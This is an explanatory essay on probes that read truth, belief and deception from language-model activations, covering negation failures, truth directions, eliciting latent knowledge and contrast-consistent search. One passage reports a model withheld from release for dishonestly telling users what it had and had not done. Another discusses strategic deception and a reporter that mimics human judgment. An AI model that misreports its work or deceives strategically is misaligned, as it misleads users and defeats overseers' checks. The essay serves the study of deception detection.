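# Truth and Deception Probes and the Concepts Their Experiments Assume

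## How a probe experiment turns a word into a measurement

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to detect a property that the model's output may not show. They build truth probes to separate true statements from false ones, belief probes to find out what the model itself takes to be true (if it takes anything to be true), and deception probes to detect when a model is misleading someone. "Truth", "belief" and "deception" are ordinary words, and philosophers disagreed about their meaning long before language models existed. That makes the experiments a good test case for whether empirical work can clarify the concepts it starts from or only inherits them.

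### Activations, directions and scores

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes it through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which is a list of typically thousands of numbers. In the usual design, an activation can depend only on its own token and earlier ones, so in "The earth is round" only the activation at "round" can draw on the whole sentence. Experimenters therefore often use the activation at the last token.

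A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. For an activation *h*, weights *w* and a constant *b*, the score is *s* = *w* · *h* + *b*. The weight vector *w* is the probe's direction, and the further an activation lies along it, the higher the score. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only *w* and *b*, until examples with the positive label score high and the rest score low.

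In an invented example, a model's activations have only three entries, and a probe has direction (2, −1, 0.5) and constant −1. If "Paris is the capital of France" produces the activation (1.2, 0.4, 0.6), its score is 2.4 − 0.4 + 0.3 − 1 = 1.3. If "Paris is the capital of Spain" produces (0.3, 0.9, 0.4), its score is 0.6 − 0.9 + 0.2 − 1 = −1.1. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), converts these scores to 0.79 and 0.25. With a cut-off at 0.5, which corresponds to a score of zero, the probe classes the first sentence as true and the second as false. The 0.79 can be read as the probe's degree of confidence, but it need not match any confidence the language model has, because training penalised the probe for its outputs and left the language model unchanged.

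Adding three more statements to the example gives three true ones that score 1.3, 0.4 and −0.3 and two false ones that score 0.1 and −1.1. Accuracy, the share of statements on the right side of the cut-off, is three out of five. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so it doesn't depend on the cut-off. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs here, which gives an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.83. Subtracting 2 from every score lowers accuracy to two out of five, because the probe now classes everything as false, but AUROC stays at 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level. An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the probe ranks the examples in reverse, so some property is still driving the scores, but it runs opposite to the label on this test set.

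### From the word to the number

The word "truth" enters the experiment through the steps around this arithmetic, not through the arithmetic itself. The experimenter chooses a word, writes examples, labels them or arranges them in pairs, extracts activations, fits the probe, scores it on a test set and names the result. An early experiment by Azaria and Mitchell, which *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* later reconstructed on another model, shows how much the experimenter decides in these steps.

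To study truth, Azaria and Mitchell devised six datasets totalling 6,084 short statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions, roughly half of them true. Such statements have settled answers, so they can be labelled true or false. "France is hexagonal" and "Caesar invaded Gaul due to his ambition" would have been poor examples because nobody could label them cleanly. So before the probe is fitted, "truth" has already narrowed to truth about matters that people can look up. The experimenters then label each true statement one and each false statement zero. Other methods do without these labels. Contrast-consistent search, for example, uses pairs of opposed statements, and the experimenter decides what counts as opposed.

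The experiment then took activations from the last token at five different layers of OPT 6.7b, a Facebook model that is small and old by present standards. Researchers who prefer later layers usually do so because they guess that the model processes grammar and word meaning first and truth, if at all, afterwards. The probes were small neural networks with four layers of their own, so they had no single direction in the sense above. Because a flexible probe can do more of the computation itself, its accuracy is weaker evidence of what the model had already computed.

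Azaria and Mitchell trained their probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. A probe that had learned only how the model processes city names would fail on animals. The design does not rule out a probe that relies on something all six topics share, such as the plain encyclopaedic style of the sentences.

The last step is to name the probe. According to *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a supervised probe most directly learns to predict the label, which matches the truth-value only where the labels are correct. The name also depends on how the researchers describe the labels. If the true statements in a dataset are also the commonly believed ones, the same column of ones and zeros could be headed "commonly believed" instead of "true". The fitting procedure would produce exactly the same probe, but the paper would present it as a probe for common belief.

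### Words that come apart

The choice of word matters partly because the candidates don't always apply together. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three relations between a system's statements, its beliefs and the world. A system is truthful if whatever it states is true, honest if it believes whatever it states, and undeluded if whatever it believes is true. An AI system that mistakes a plane for a bird and outputs "It's a bird" is honest but deluded, and its statement is false. If it outputs "It's a plane" because its users like planes, while still believing that it sees a bird, the statement is true but the system is dishonest.

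To check truthfulness, one compares a statement with the world, and to check honesty, one compares it with the speaker's belief, which a belief probe is meant to measure. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a public standard, partly because it avoids the question of what it means for an AI system to believe something. They also see a loophole in honesty. If training rewards both false statements and honesty, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehoods. Such a system would count as honest even under a perfect belief probe. They commit to little about how to ascribe beliefs, but they expect a good procedure to find beliefs that predict what the system does where it acts competently and that correspond naturally to the computations behind its behaviour.

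Whether a speaker is lying or deceiving also depends on their purpose. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) discusses cases that distinguish a statement's truth from the speaker's belief, and both from the speaker's purpose.

| Case | Is the statement true? | Does the speaker believe it? | Does the speaker mean to create a false belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
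| George, mistaken, tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction | No | Yes | No |
| Sophie, who has homework, tells Nicole that she has none | No | No | Yes |
| A prisoner in a Sartre story sends his interrogators to a cemetery where, unknown to him, his comrade really is hiding | Yes | No | Yes |
| John asks Mary if she has seen her ex-boyfriend; she answers that he has been ill for two weeks, which he has, but she had a date with him last night | Yes | Yes | Yes |
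| A guilty student denies cheating to a dean, not expecting belief, because the dean punishes only those who confess | No | No | No |

George makes an honest mistake. Mary tries to deceive John without saying anything false or anything she disbelieves. Sophie lies by any definition. The prisoner also lies by most definitions, even though what he says is true, because lying depends on what the speaker believes.

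Whether the student lied depends on the definition. The most widely accepted one requires the speaker to intend that the listener believe the statement, and by that standard he did not lie. The philosophers Don Fallis and Andreas Stokke drop this requirement and hold that to lie is to assert what one believes to be false, so they would count his statement as a lie. Their definition is more practical for probing because the experimenter can leave the listener out. Deception, however, does involve a listener. The encyclopedia uses "deceive" only for attempts that succeed, so if Nicole sees through Sophie, Sophie has lied but not deceived her. Someone who monitors a model cares about the attempt whether or not it works, and for that purpose deception is behaviour meant to produce a false belief in someone, with or without a false statement.

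Evans and colleagues use "lie" in another way. Because it is unclear how to ascribe beliefs to present systems, they define an AI lie as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. This definition requires neither belief nor intent. An experimenter using it would have to vary the circumstances and see whether the system's statements followed the facts or its own advantage. An experimenter using Fallis's definition would first have to establish what the system believes, so the two would produce different datasets of "lies".

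*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* also distinguishes strategic deception, in which a system plans to mislead, from other ways of producing falsehoods. Strategic deception is the case that worries safety researchers most. A strategic deceiver would behave differently if the state of the world were different. A model trained always to output that the sky is green would not, and neither would one that flatters every user alike. Both produce falsehoods, but on this account neither is strategically deceptive.

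If every false statement in a dataset is also disbelieved by the speaker and meant to mislead, and every other statement is true and sincere, the labels fit "false", "disbelieved" and "deceptive" equally well. Such a dataset can't be used to tell these three properties apart.

The word "deception" has consequences outside the laboratory. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal's report, which Mint ran as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, gave "higher levels of deception" as one reason, meaning that the model was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done.

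### Why researchers wanted to look inside

The easy way to find out what a model takes to be true is to ask it, and EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes some variation on asking as the most common approach. But training shapes the model's answers, and it may reward something other than accurate reports. Working at the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this worry into a research problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

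"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the running example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. A learned predictor takes the camera feed and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage people would approve of. Some of those actions keep the diamond safe. Others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks just as good. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must account for the tampering somewhere in its computation. In that sense it "knows" something that the people watching do not, and the problem is how to extract that knowledge.

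An obvious attempt is to train a second output, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The training questions come from situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and one hopes that the reporter will go on answering correctly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training cannot tell apart:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's own variables into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is in the vault.
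- The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted footage, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

On the training questions, the translator and the simulator give identical answers and have identical loss, the error score that training reduces. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, which is when somebody needs the answer. Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse by favoring the simulator, because it reproduces human mistakes and the translator does not.

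This argument rests on a constructed case and is presented that way. It assumes that both the predictor and the human reason by a tidy form of probabilistic inference, and a training strategy counts as a failure if it breaks in any coherent scenario, however unlikely. The claim is only that it isn't obvious whether real training would find the simulator or the alternative. That uncertainty explains the appeal of probes, since a reading from the activations might get at what the model has worked out without relying on its answers. But probes may not escape the problem, because people also write their labels, and a probe might just as well pick up what people would say.

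Christiano and colleagues also deliberately chose a plain question, which was whether a camera shows what is happening in a room. They point out that this is a matter of objective fact, not a claim about what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". Researchers who build deception probes are trying to measure harder concepts like lying.

### Confused concepts and inherited ones

Better data might in principle separate the translator from the simulator, because both are clear ideas. A muddled idea needs a different remedy, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment, calls deconfusion. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) defines it as getting to where one can "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". The post uses infinity as an example. A ten-year-old asks how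 8 plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were almost as confused. No measurement would have helped them, because they lacked the concepts that Georg Cantor and other mathematicians later developed and that students can now learn.

"Deception", applied to a language model, could be confused in a similar way. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* sets out several ways in which a description in terms of beliefs and intentions might relate to the underlying computation. Deception might be a single internal variable, which would suit a probe well, or it might be a bundle of simpler states or several overlapping mechanisms. It might also correspond to no identifiable internal state. A chess program can in effect know that one move is better than another because its search through possible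 games gives that result, though no single stored quantity records the fact. If deception is like that, it is a confused question to ask which direction represents it, even though the fitting procedure will still return a direction.

The weak form of the inheritance claim is that the designer supplies the concept an experiment is about. The steps from word to number make this hard to deny. Azaria and Mitchell, for example, decided what the labels of one and zero meant before fitting their probe to them. The strong form adds that the experiment cannot correct the concept. On this view, researchers can always attribute a disappointing score to a bad dataset, the wrong layer or a weak probe, so anyone who concludes that the concept is at fault needs an argument from outside the experiment.

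The strong form does not follow from the weak one. A surveyor can start with a faulty map and return with measurements that don't fit it. MIRI's post, despite its interest in theory, is also compatible with this. Its new research directions involved building software to test the researchers' intuitions, and it describes how Faraday filled hundreds of pages with laboratory notes on electromagnetism, guided by ideas he could not formalise, before Maxwell compressed them into a few lines of mathematics. Faraday's experiments plainly contributed to the new concepts, but they might not have produced them without Maxwell, and a defender of the strong form can answer that it was Maxwell who corrected the old ones.

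For probes, evidence against the strong form would be a result that persisted even with better data or a better probe, and that gave researchers reason to split, narrow or give up the word they began with. Showing that researchers changed their minds after an experiment is not enough.

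## What true and false labels leave undetermined

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built most of their true and false statements from tables. The row for hydrogen lists the atomic number 1, which gives the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". To make a false statement, they used the value from another row chosen at random, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They made statements about cities, inventions, animals and companies the same way. For scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each, and dropped 48 statements that at least one of two human annotators questioned.

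Probes on the best of the five OPT-6.7B layers tested averaged 71% accuracy on topics left out of training, ranging from 61% on animals to 81% on cities and companies. Asking OPT-6.7B directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, gave only 54%, so the activations contained information that this prompting method did not elicit. The probes' average rose to 83% on LLaMA 2 7B.

The change of topic was a real test, but the grammar hardly changed. Almost every statement, on every topic, was a plain affirmative sentence.

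### Adding a "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30B, a larger Meta model with 60 layers. They added a seventh dataset of 10,000 statements about capitals and kept the best of ten probes for each topic and layer. On held-out topics, accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 97% on capitals, a dataset that overlaps heavily with the one on cities.

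They then negated some of the facts and company statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, some negations in training | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
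| 60 (last) | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 | 0.722 | 0.555 | 0.567 |
| 56 | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 | 0.766 | 0.460 | 0.629 |
| 52 | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 | 0.742 | 0.431 | 0.596 |

Probes trained only on affirmative statements scored below chance on negated statements in five of six cases. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on all seven affirmative datasets, which included the affirmative versions of the test statements. They also added negated company statements to the training data when testing on negated facts, and negated facts when testing on negated company statements. Accuracy rose, but only to between 53% and 63%. They concluded that the original probes had probably found some feature that correlates with truth on the training data, rather than truth itself.

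The second attempt was weaker than it looks because, going by the dataset sizes, the 550 negated company statements made up only about 3% of the training examples for the facts test. A probe could get nearly all of them wrong and still fit the training data well. Commenters on *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, the authors' short version of the paper, also suggested that late layers may be a poor place to probe. One reported that the best probe for a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B, came from layer 22 of 80.

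### Truth, and truth times polarity

The scores below chance need a separate explanation. We can code truth as +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and polarity as +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

| Statement | Truth | Polarity | Truth × polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 |
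| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Truth and the product are the same label in the two affirmative rows and opposite labels in the two negated rows. The product is whether the sentence names a city together with its own country. A probe trained on affirmative statements could be tracking either property. If it tracked only the product, and did so equally well everywhere, its 82% accuracy on facts would become 18% on negated facts. The actual accuracy on negated facts is 37%, which is between 18% and 82%, so the probe is more likely tracking a mixture of both properties.

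Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, wrote such a mixture as a formula. With *τ* for truth and *p* for polarity, they approximate the activation of a statement as

*a* ≈ *μ* + *τ* *t*<sub>G</sub> + *τp* *t*<sub>P</sub>

where *μ* is the average activation for the dataset, *t*<sub>G</sub> is a general truth direction, and *t*<sub>P</sub> is a polarity-sensitive one that points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. When every *p* is +1, the formula reduces to *μ* + *τ*(*t*<sub>G</sub> + *t*<sub>P</sub>). Only the sum of the two directions affects the data, and no number of affirmative statements can show how the sum divides.

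Suppose a probe takes that sum as its direction. On negated statements, the average true statement then outscores the average false one by

2(*t*<sub>G</sub> + *t*<sub>P</sub>) · (*t*<sub>G</sub> − *t*<sub>P</sub>) = 2(|*t*<sub>G</sub>|² − |*t*<sub>P</sub>|²)

which is negative whenever *t*<sub>P</sub> is the longer vector. If *t*<sub>G</sub> = (1, 0) and *t*<sub>P</sub> = (0, 1.5), the probe direction is (1, 1.5). Leaving out *μ*, true and false affirmative statements score 3.25 and −3.25, while true and false negated ones score −1.25 and 1.25. Real activations scatter around these averages, and the scatter blurs the narrow gap more than the wide one. The result would be a good score on affirmative statements and a weakly reversed one on negated statements, much like the scores on LLaMA 30B.

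The remedy is to include both affirmative and negated statements. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of small models, presents each fact in four forms, true and false, affirmative and negated. Subtracting the average false activation from the average true one, separately for affirmative and negated statements, gives two directions. Their sum is the general direction, and their difference is the polarity-sensitive one.

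Bürger and colleagues fitted their formula to equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements on six topics, using layer 12 of LLaMA 3 8B. On held-out topics, *t*<sub>G</sub> separated true from false statements with an AUROC close to one for both polarities. The AUROC for *t*<sub>P</sub> was close to one on affirmative statements and close to zero on negated ones. A classifier based on *t*<sub>G</sub> reached 93.9% accuracy on new topics. Ordinary logistic regression on the same balanced data reached 94.6%, so the balanced data seem to matter more here than the new method. The *t*<sub>G</sub> classifier also did well on conjunctions, disjunctions and German translations.

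They also removed both directions from the activations and trained a new probe. It still separated true from false statements about cities, but along a direction that did not transfer to other topics. So the model also encodes something specific to cities that correlates with truth in those statements, and a probe trained on cities alone could have used it.

The two-dimensional picture depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on new examples. But on the negated versions, AUROC was close to zero in layers 4 to 10, meaning the probes almost always scored false statements above true ones. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation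 and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third, and in the middle layers the general direction dominated and the reversal disappeared. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the pair of directions as a stage in the model's processing. That doesn't easily explain the failure on LLaMA 30B, where the probes came from the last few layers, but that model was older and the probes were not linear.

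*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also disputes the negation result, hypothesising that transfer depends more on the language model than on the probe. It counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, which is a low bar. Poulis and colleagues summarise its results as showing that probes transfer well across simple logical changes and less well to harder question sets.

The negation experiments showed that a claim about what certain probes measured was wrong. Everyone involved could recognise the failure because they already knew that "not" reverses a truth-value, so the experiments did not correct anyone's concept of truth.

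### Is it only likely text?

Language models also tend to assign higher probabilities to true sentences than to false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023) measured this on LLaMA 2 70B in *The Geometry of Truth*. Truth and log probability correlated at 0.95 for simple Spanish translations and at 0.85 for locations of cities. For the negated versions, the correlations were −0.89 and −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though that completion makes the sentence false.

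One control used probes trained on nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on Spanish translations but worse than chance on some other datasets, especially those where likely sentences tend to be false. So likelihood alone cannot explain probes that work on both affirmative and negated statements.

Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, so that a probe would not fail merely because the model didn't know the answer. On the 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA 2, probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", together with their "smaller than" counterparts, scored above 95% on Spanish translations. Statements about numbers and Spanish vocabulary have little in common besides being true or false, so this is much better evidence that the probes track truth than transfer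 from cities to companies. In the 13B model, true and false statements separated along opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", but in the 70B model they separated along a common direction.

They also changed the activations to see whether the model's answers would change too. They showed the model two translations marked TRUE or FALSE, then a third to label. While the model processed a false translation, they added the probe's direction to certain activations, scaled to raise the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. They measured the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, and expressed the change as a fraction of the normal difference between true and false statements. Suppose, for example, that this measure averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, a difference of 1.2. If the intervention raises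 the average for false statements to 0.42, the increase is 1.02, and dividing by 1.2 gives an effect of 0.85.

Probes with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how much their directions influence the model. In the 13B model, two probes trained on affirmative and negated city statements were about equally accurate. The direction found by logistic regression had an effect of only 0.33, while the direction computed by subtracting the average false activation from the average true one had a much larger effect.

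The interventions are less good at distinguishing truth from properties that correlate with it. A direction trained only on likely and unlikely text, again by subtracting averages, had an effect of 0.70 in the 13B model, and Marks and Tegmark say they cannot explain why it worked so well. This may be partly because they measured every effect on affirmative Spanish translations. Truth, likelihood and the product of truth and polarity all nearly coincide on those statements, so negated translations would have been a harder test.

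### Statements that people can label

Experimenters could deal with polarity and likelihood because they could think of sentences where these don't match truth and could still label those sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that this is possible for every property a probe might track instead of truth. They argue that a sentence is useful in training only if people can label it without dispute and the model could have learned whether it is true. Among sentences that meet both conditions, truth coincides with many other properties. Their list includes "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks", "true and verifiable", "true or ambiguous" and "believed by person X".

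Labelling errors can favour a concept other than truth, such as common belief. The scientific facts dataset contained the sentence "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch", which is widely believed but not unambiguously true. If it is labelled "true", a probe for common belief will match the label.

More varied data would rule out some of these rivals, but only those for which someone can label the sentences that distinguish the rival from truth.

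| Rival property | Sentences that would separate it from truth | Can an experimenter label them? |
|---|---|---|
| True and free of negation | True negated statements | Yes |
| True and written in the style of Wikipedia | The same facts in slang or dialogue | Yes |
| Commonly believed | Popular misconceptions, obscure facts, unfamiliar sums | Yes, with a reference work or a calculator |
| Accepted by the scientific community | Errors that scientists currently share | Not until someone has exposed the error |
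| True and verifiable | Truths that nobody can verify | No |
| Classified as true by the labelling procedure | Sentences that the procedure gets wrong | No |

Common belief is easier to separate from truth than it may seem. However, Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple statements cannot be used to distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". The same is true of the statements Bürger and colleagues used.

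The rival in the last row of the table is not on Levinstein and Herrmann's list, but it follows from their reasoning, and no dataset can rule it out. Whether the labels come from a reliable website's table, two annotators or a panel of experts, "the procedure classifies this sentence as true" agrees with every label in the data. If the procedure is wrong about a sentence, that sentence is either missing from the data or mislabelled, and a wrong label favours the rival. Wrong labels also favour Christiano and colleagues' human simulator, which answers as a person would. Better procedures reduce the difference between the rival and truth. An experimenter could, for instance, label predictions after the events, which would separate truth from anything people believed when the model was trained. But then the model may not have been in a position to know the answers, which was the other condition.

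This ambiguity affects any classifier trained on labels. Cow photographs, however varied, fit both "cow" and "animal that an annotator would call a cow". The difference rarely matters for cows, because annotators are rarely wrong about them. It matters for truth probes because people want to use them on questions that the labellers could not have answered.

The argument does not show that any particular probe tracks a rival concept instead of truth. For a probe to track a rival, the activations must also encode it in a form the probe can use. Common belief is a more serious candidate than the beliefs of some person X, because training gives a model much more reason to represent what people generally write than whether X believes that Bhopal is in India.

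Some rival interpretations of a probe can be tested without labels. A probe for "true and verifiable" should give low scores to both "France is hexagonal" and its negation, while a probe for "true or ambiguous" should give high scores to both. A truth probe should put them on opposite sides, if the sentence has a truth-value. A probe for common belief would often do the same, so this check often wouldn't rule it out. Contrast-consistent search builds a similar requirement into training, though when Levinstein and Herrmann tried it, their probes mostly detected the presence of negation. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) instead uses a probe with more than two classes, so that a statement need not count as either true or false.

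### How far the directions transfer

Transfer experiments give indirect evidence about rival descriptions of what a probe measures, because each description predicts different failures. In Poulis and colleagues' study, a probe trained on single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" separated true from false city statements, negated city statements and pairs of city statements joined by "and", with an average AUROC of 0.96. The sums used random numbers, and few people have an opinion on most of them until they do the calculation. "Found in textbooks" is therefore a poor description of what this probe measured, and so is "commonly believed", unless it means "what people would believe if they checked".

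Probes transferred poorly to tasks that needed several steps. One dataset used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained directly on it reached an AUROC of 0.82, so the activations contained a usable signal. A probe trained on the same kind of statement with two cities, which the model can compare directly without counting, reached only 0.57 on the five-city statements. The best direction also changed when the prompt asked "Is the following correct?" before a simple city statement, and was almost at right angles to the one found without the question. If the probes were finding a single property, encoded in one place whenever the model processes a statement, the direction should not change this much. But the harder statements were also longer, and all four models were small, with at most about nine billion parameters.

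In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using five kinds of statement, all of which they chose to label "true" or "false". The statements were true or false by definition, as a matter of empirical fact, by logic, in fiction or in ethics. A probe trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is labelled "true", although Frodo never existed. "I told the jury the correct information" is labelled "true" because the act is ethical, and nothing in the dataset establishes whether the speaker told the jury anything. A probe for correctness about the world has no obvious reason to sort such sentences well. The transfer therefore fits a broader property, perhaps something like "acceptable" or "as it should be", at least as well as it fits a general truth direction.

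The same probes barely beat chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two kinds of lie. In one, the model gave up its earlier answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt asked for a dishonest speaker, so true statements counted as lies. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues infer that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single kind of truth fails to find it. As they argue, failed transfer doesn't prove that no general direction exists. But a direction that sorts examples from every training dataset need not stand for one property, especially when the labels mean different things in different datasets. Their interventions add to the doubt. Pushing activations along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while pushing along the general direction made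 it slightly worse.

Results for conversations are mixed too. Bürger and colleagues' classifier separated 49 clear lies from 55 clearly truthful replies with 94% accuracy in role-play scenarios, such as one in which an estate agent has a reason to hide a termite problem. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found good transfer to short conversations that ended in a lie, but weaker transfer to other formats. Adding a fixed closing phrase asking the model to think about truths and lies in the conversation improved transfer considerably.

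Personas are even harder for probes to handle. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer as characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and had people review the 8,916 responses. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed, particularly when correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona. If a probe does worse when the persona stays fixed, some of its earlier success may have come from recognising the persona. The paper, which Bürger co-wrote, calls for training data in which truth is no longer correlated with such confounding concepts.

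A model might well develop a truth direction without labelled examples. Azaria and Mitchell pointed out that text that has just said the sun orbits the Earth is more likely to continue with a correction, so telling true from false helps a model predict what comes next. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can happen in a very small model. In its training data, true statements appeared alongside other true statements and false ones alongside false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and later came to separate true from false along a line, which improved its predictions. But this only requires the model to recognise which statements tend to appear together. If real training text works the same way, an error that textbooks repeat would probably end up on the true side, since it appears among statements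 that are mostly correct.

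## How contrast-consistent search builds truth into pairs and a loss

Human labels limit what a supervised truth probe can show, because "true" and "what the labellers call true" agree on every training example. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth in a model's activations without labels. They argued that truth obeys logical rules, for instance that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and that few other features in a language model are likely to obey the same rules. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), therefore looks for a direction in the activations that obeys these rules.

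The method also ignores the model's own answers, which may repeat human misconceptions or contain errors that human raters can't detect.

### From a question to a probability

CCS starts from yes-no questions without answers and turns each one into a contrast pair. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes *x*⁺, "Are cats mammals? Yes", and *x*⁻, "Are cats mammals? No". The language model processes the two texts separately, and the experimenter records its activations at the last token of each, *h*⁺ and *h*⁻.

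These activations should differ for two reasons. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one text is true and the other false. A probe for the final word would be useless, but it could be perfectly consistent, giving every "Yes" text a probability of 1 and every "No" text a probability of 0. Burns and colleagues therefore compute the average activation of all the "Yes" texts, *μ*⁺, and of all the "No" texts, *μ*⁻, and subtract each average from its own group:

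*z*⁺ = *h*⁺ − *μ*⁺ and *z*⁻ = *h*⁻ − *μ*⁻

They also rescale the activations, but that step matters less.

Suppose activations have only two entries, one for the final word (5 for "Yes", 1 for "No") and one for truth (1 for true, −1 for false). If "Yes" is the right answer to half of the questions, "Yes" texts average (5, 0) and "No" texts average (1, 0). Subtracting the matching average moves "Are cats mammals? Yes" from (5, 1) to (0, 1) and "Are cats mammals? No" from (1, −1) to (0, −1), so the two activations now differ only in the entry for truth.

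A linear probe with weights *w* and constant *b* then gives each text a score, which the logistic function turns into a probability, *p*⁺ for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))²

confidence loss = min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe that always gave 0.5 would achieve this, so the confidence loss penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero.

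| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

To answer a question, CCS averages two estimates of the probability of "Yes", *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. In the first row of the table, that gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. The prediction is "Yes" because 0.85 is above 0.5, assuming that a high probability means "true". The loss doesn't determine whether it means "true" or "false". In the last row, which reverses the first, high probabilities mean "false", and the loss is slightly lower.

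The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when *p*⁺ is greater than *p*⁻. The constant *b* is the same in both scores and cancels, so the prediction depends only on whether *w* · (*z*⁺ − *z*⁻) is positive. CCS therefore classifies each question by the difference between its two activations.

The number 0.85 may not reflect the language model's own confidence, because the confidence loss rewards extreme probabilities however uncertain the model is. Doubling *w* and *b* would also push every probability further from 0.5 without changing any prediction. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), which builds on CCS, nonetheless says that the probe's output can be read as "the model's internal estimate of the truth".

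### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models, all now old, and on ten datasets converted into two-choice questions. They compared it with zero-shot prompting, in which the model gets the question without worked examples and the more probable answer counts as its prediction. Models often favour one answer regardless of the question, so the researchers also calibrated this baseline by shifting the cut-off until half of the predictions went each way. They used logistic regression, trained on the same activations with the correct labels, as a ceiling.

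| Accuracy (%) | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.0 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

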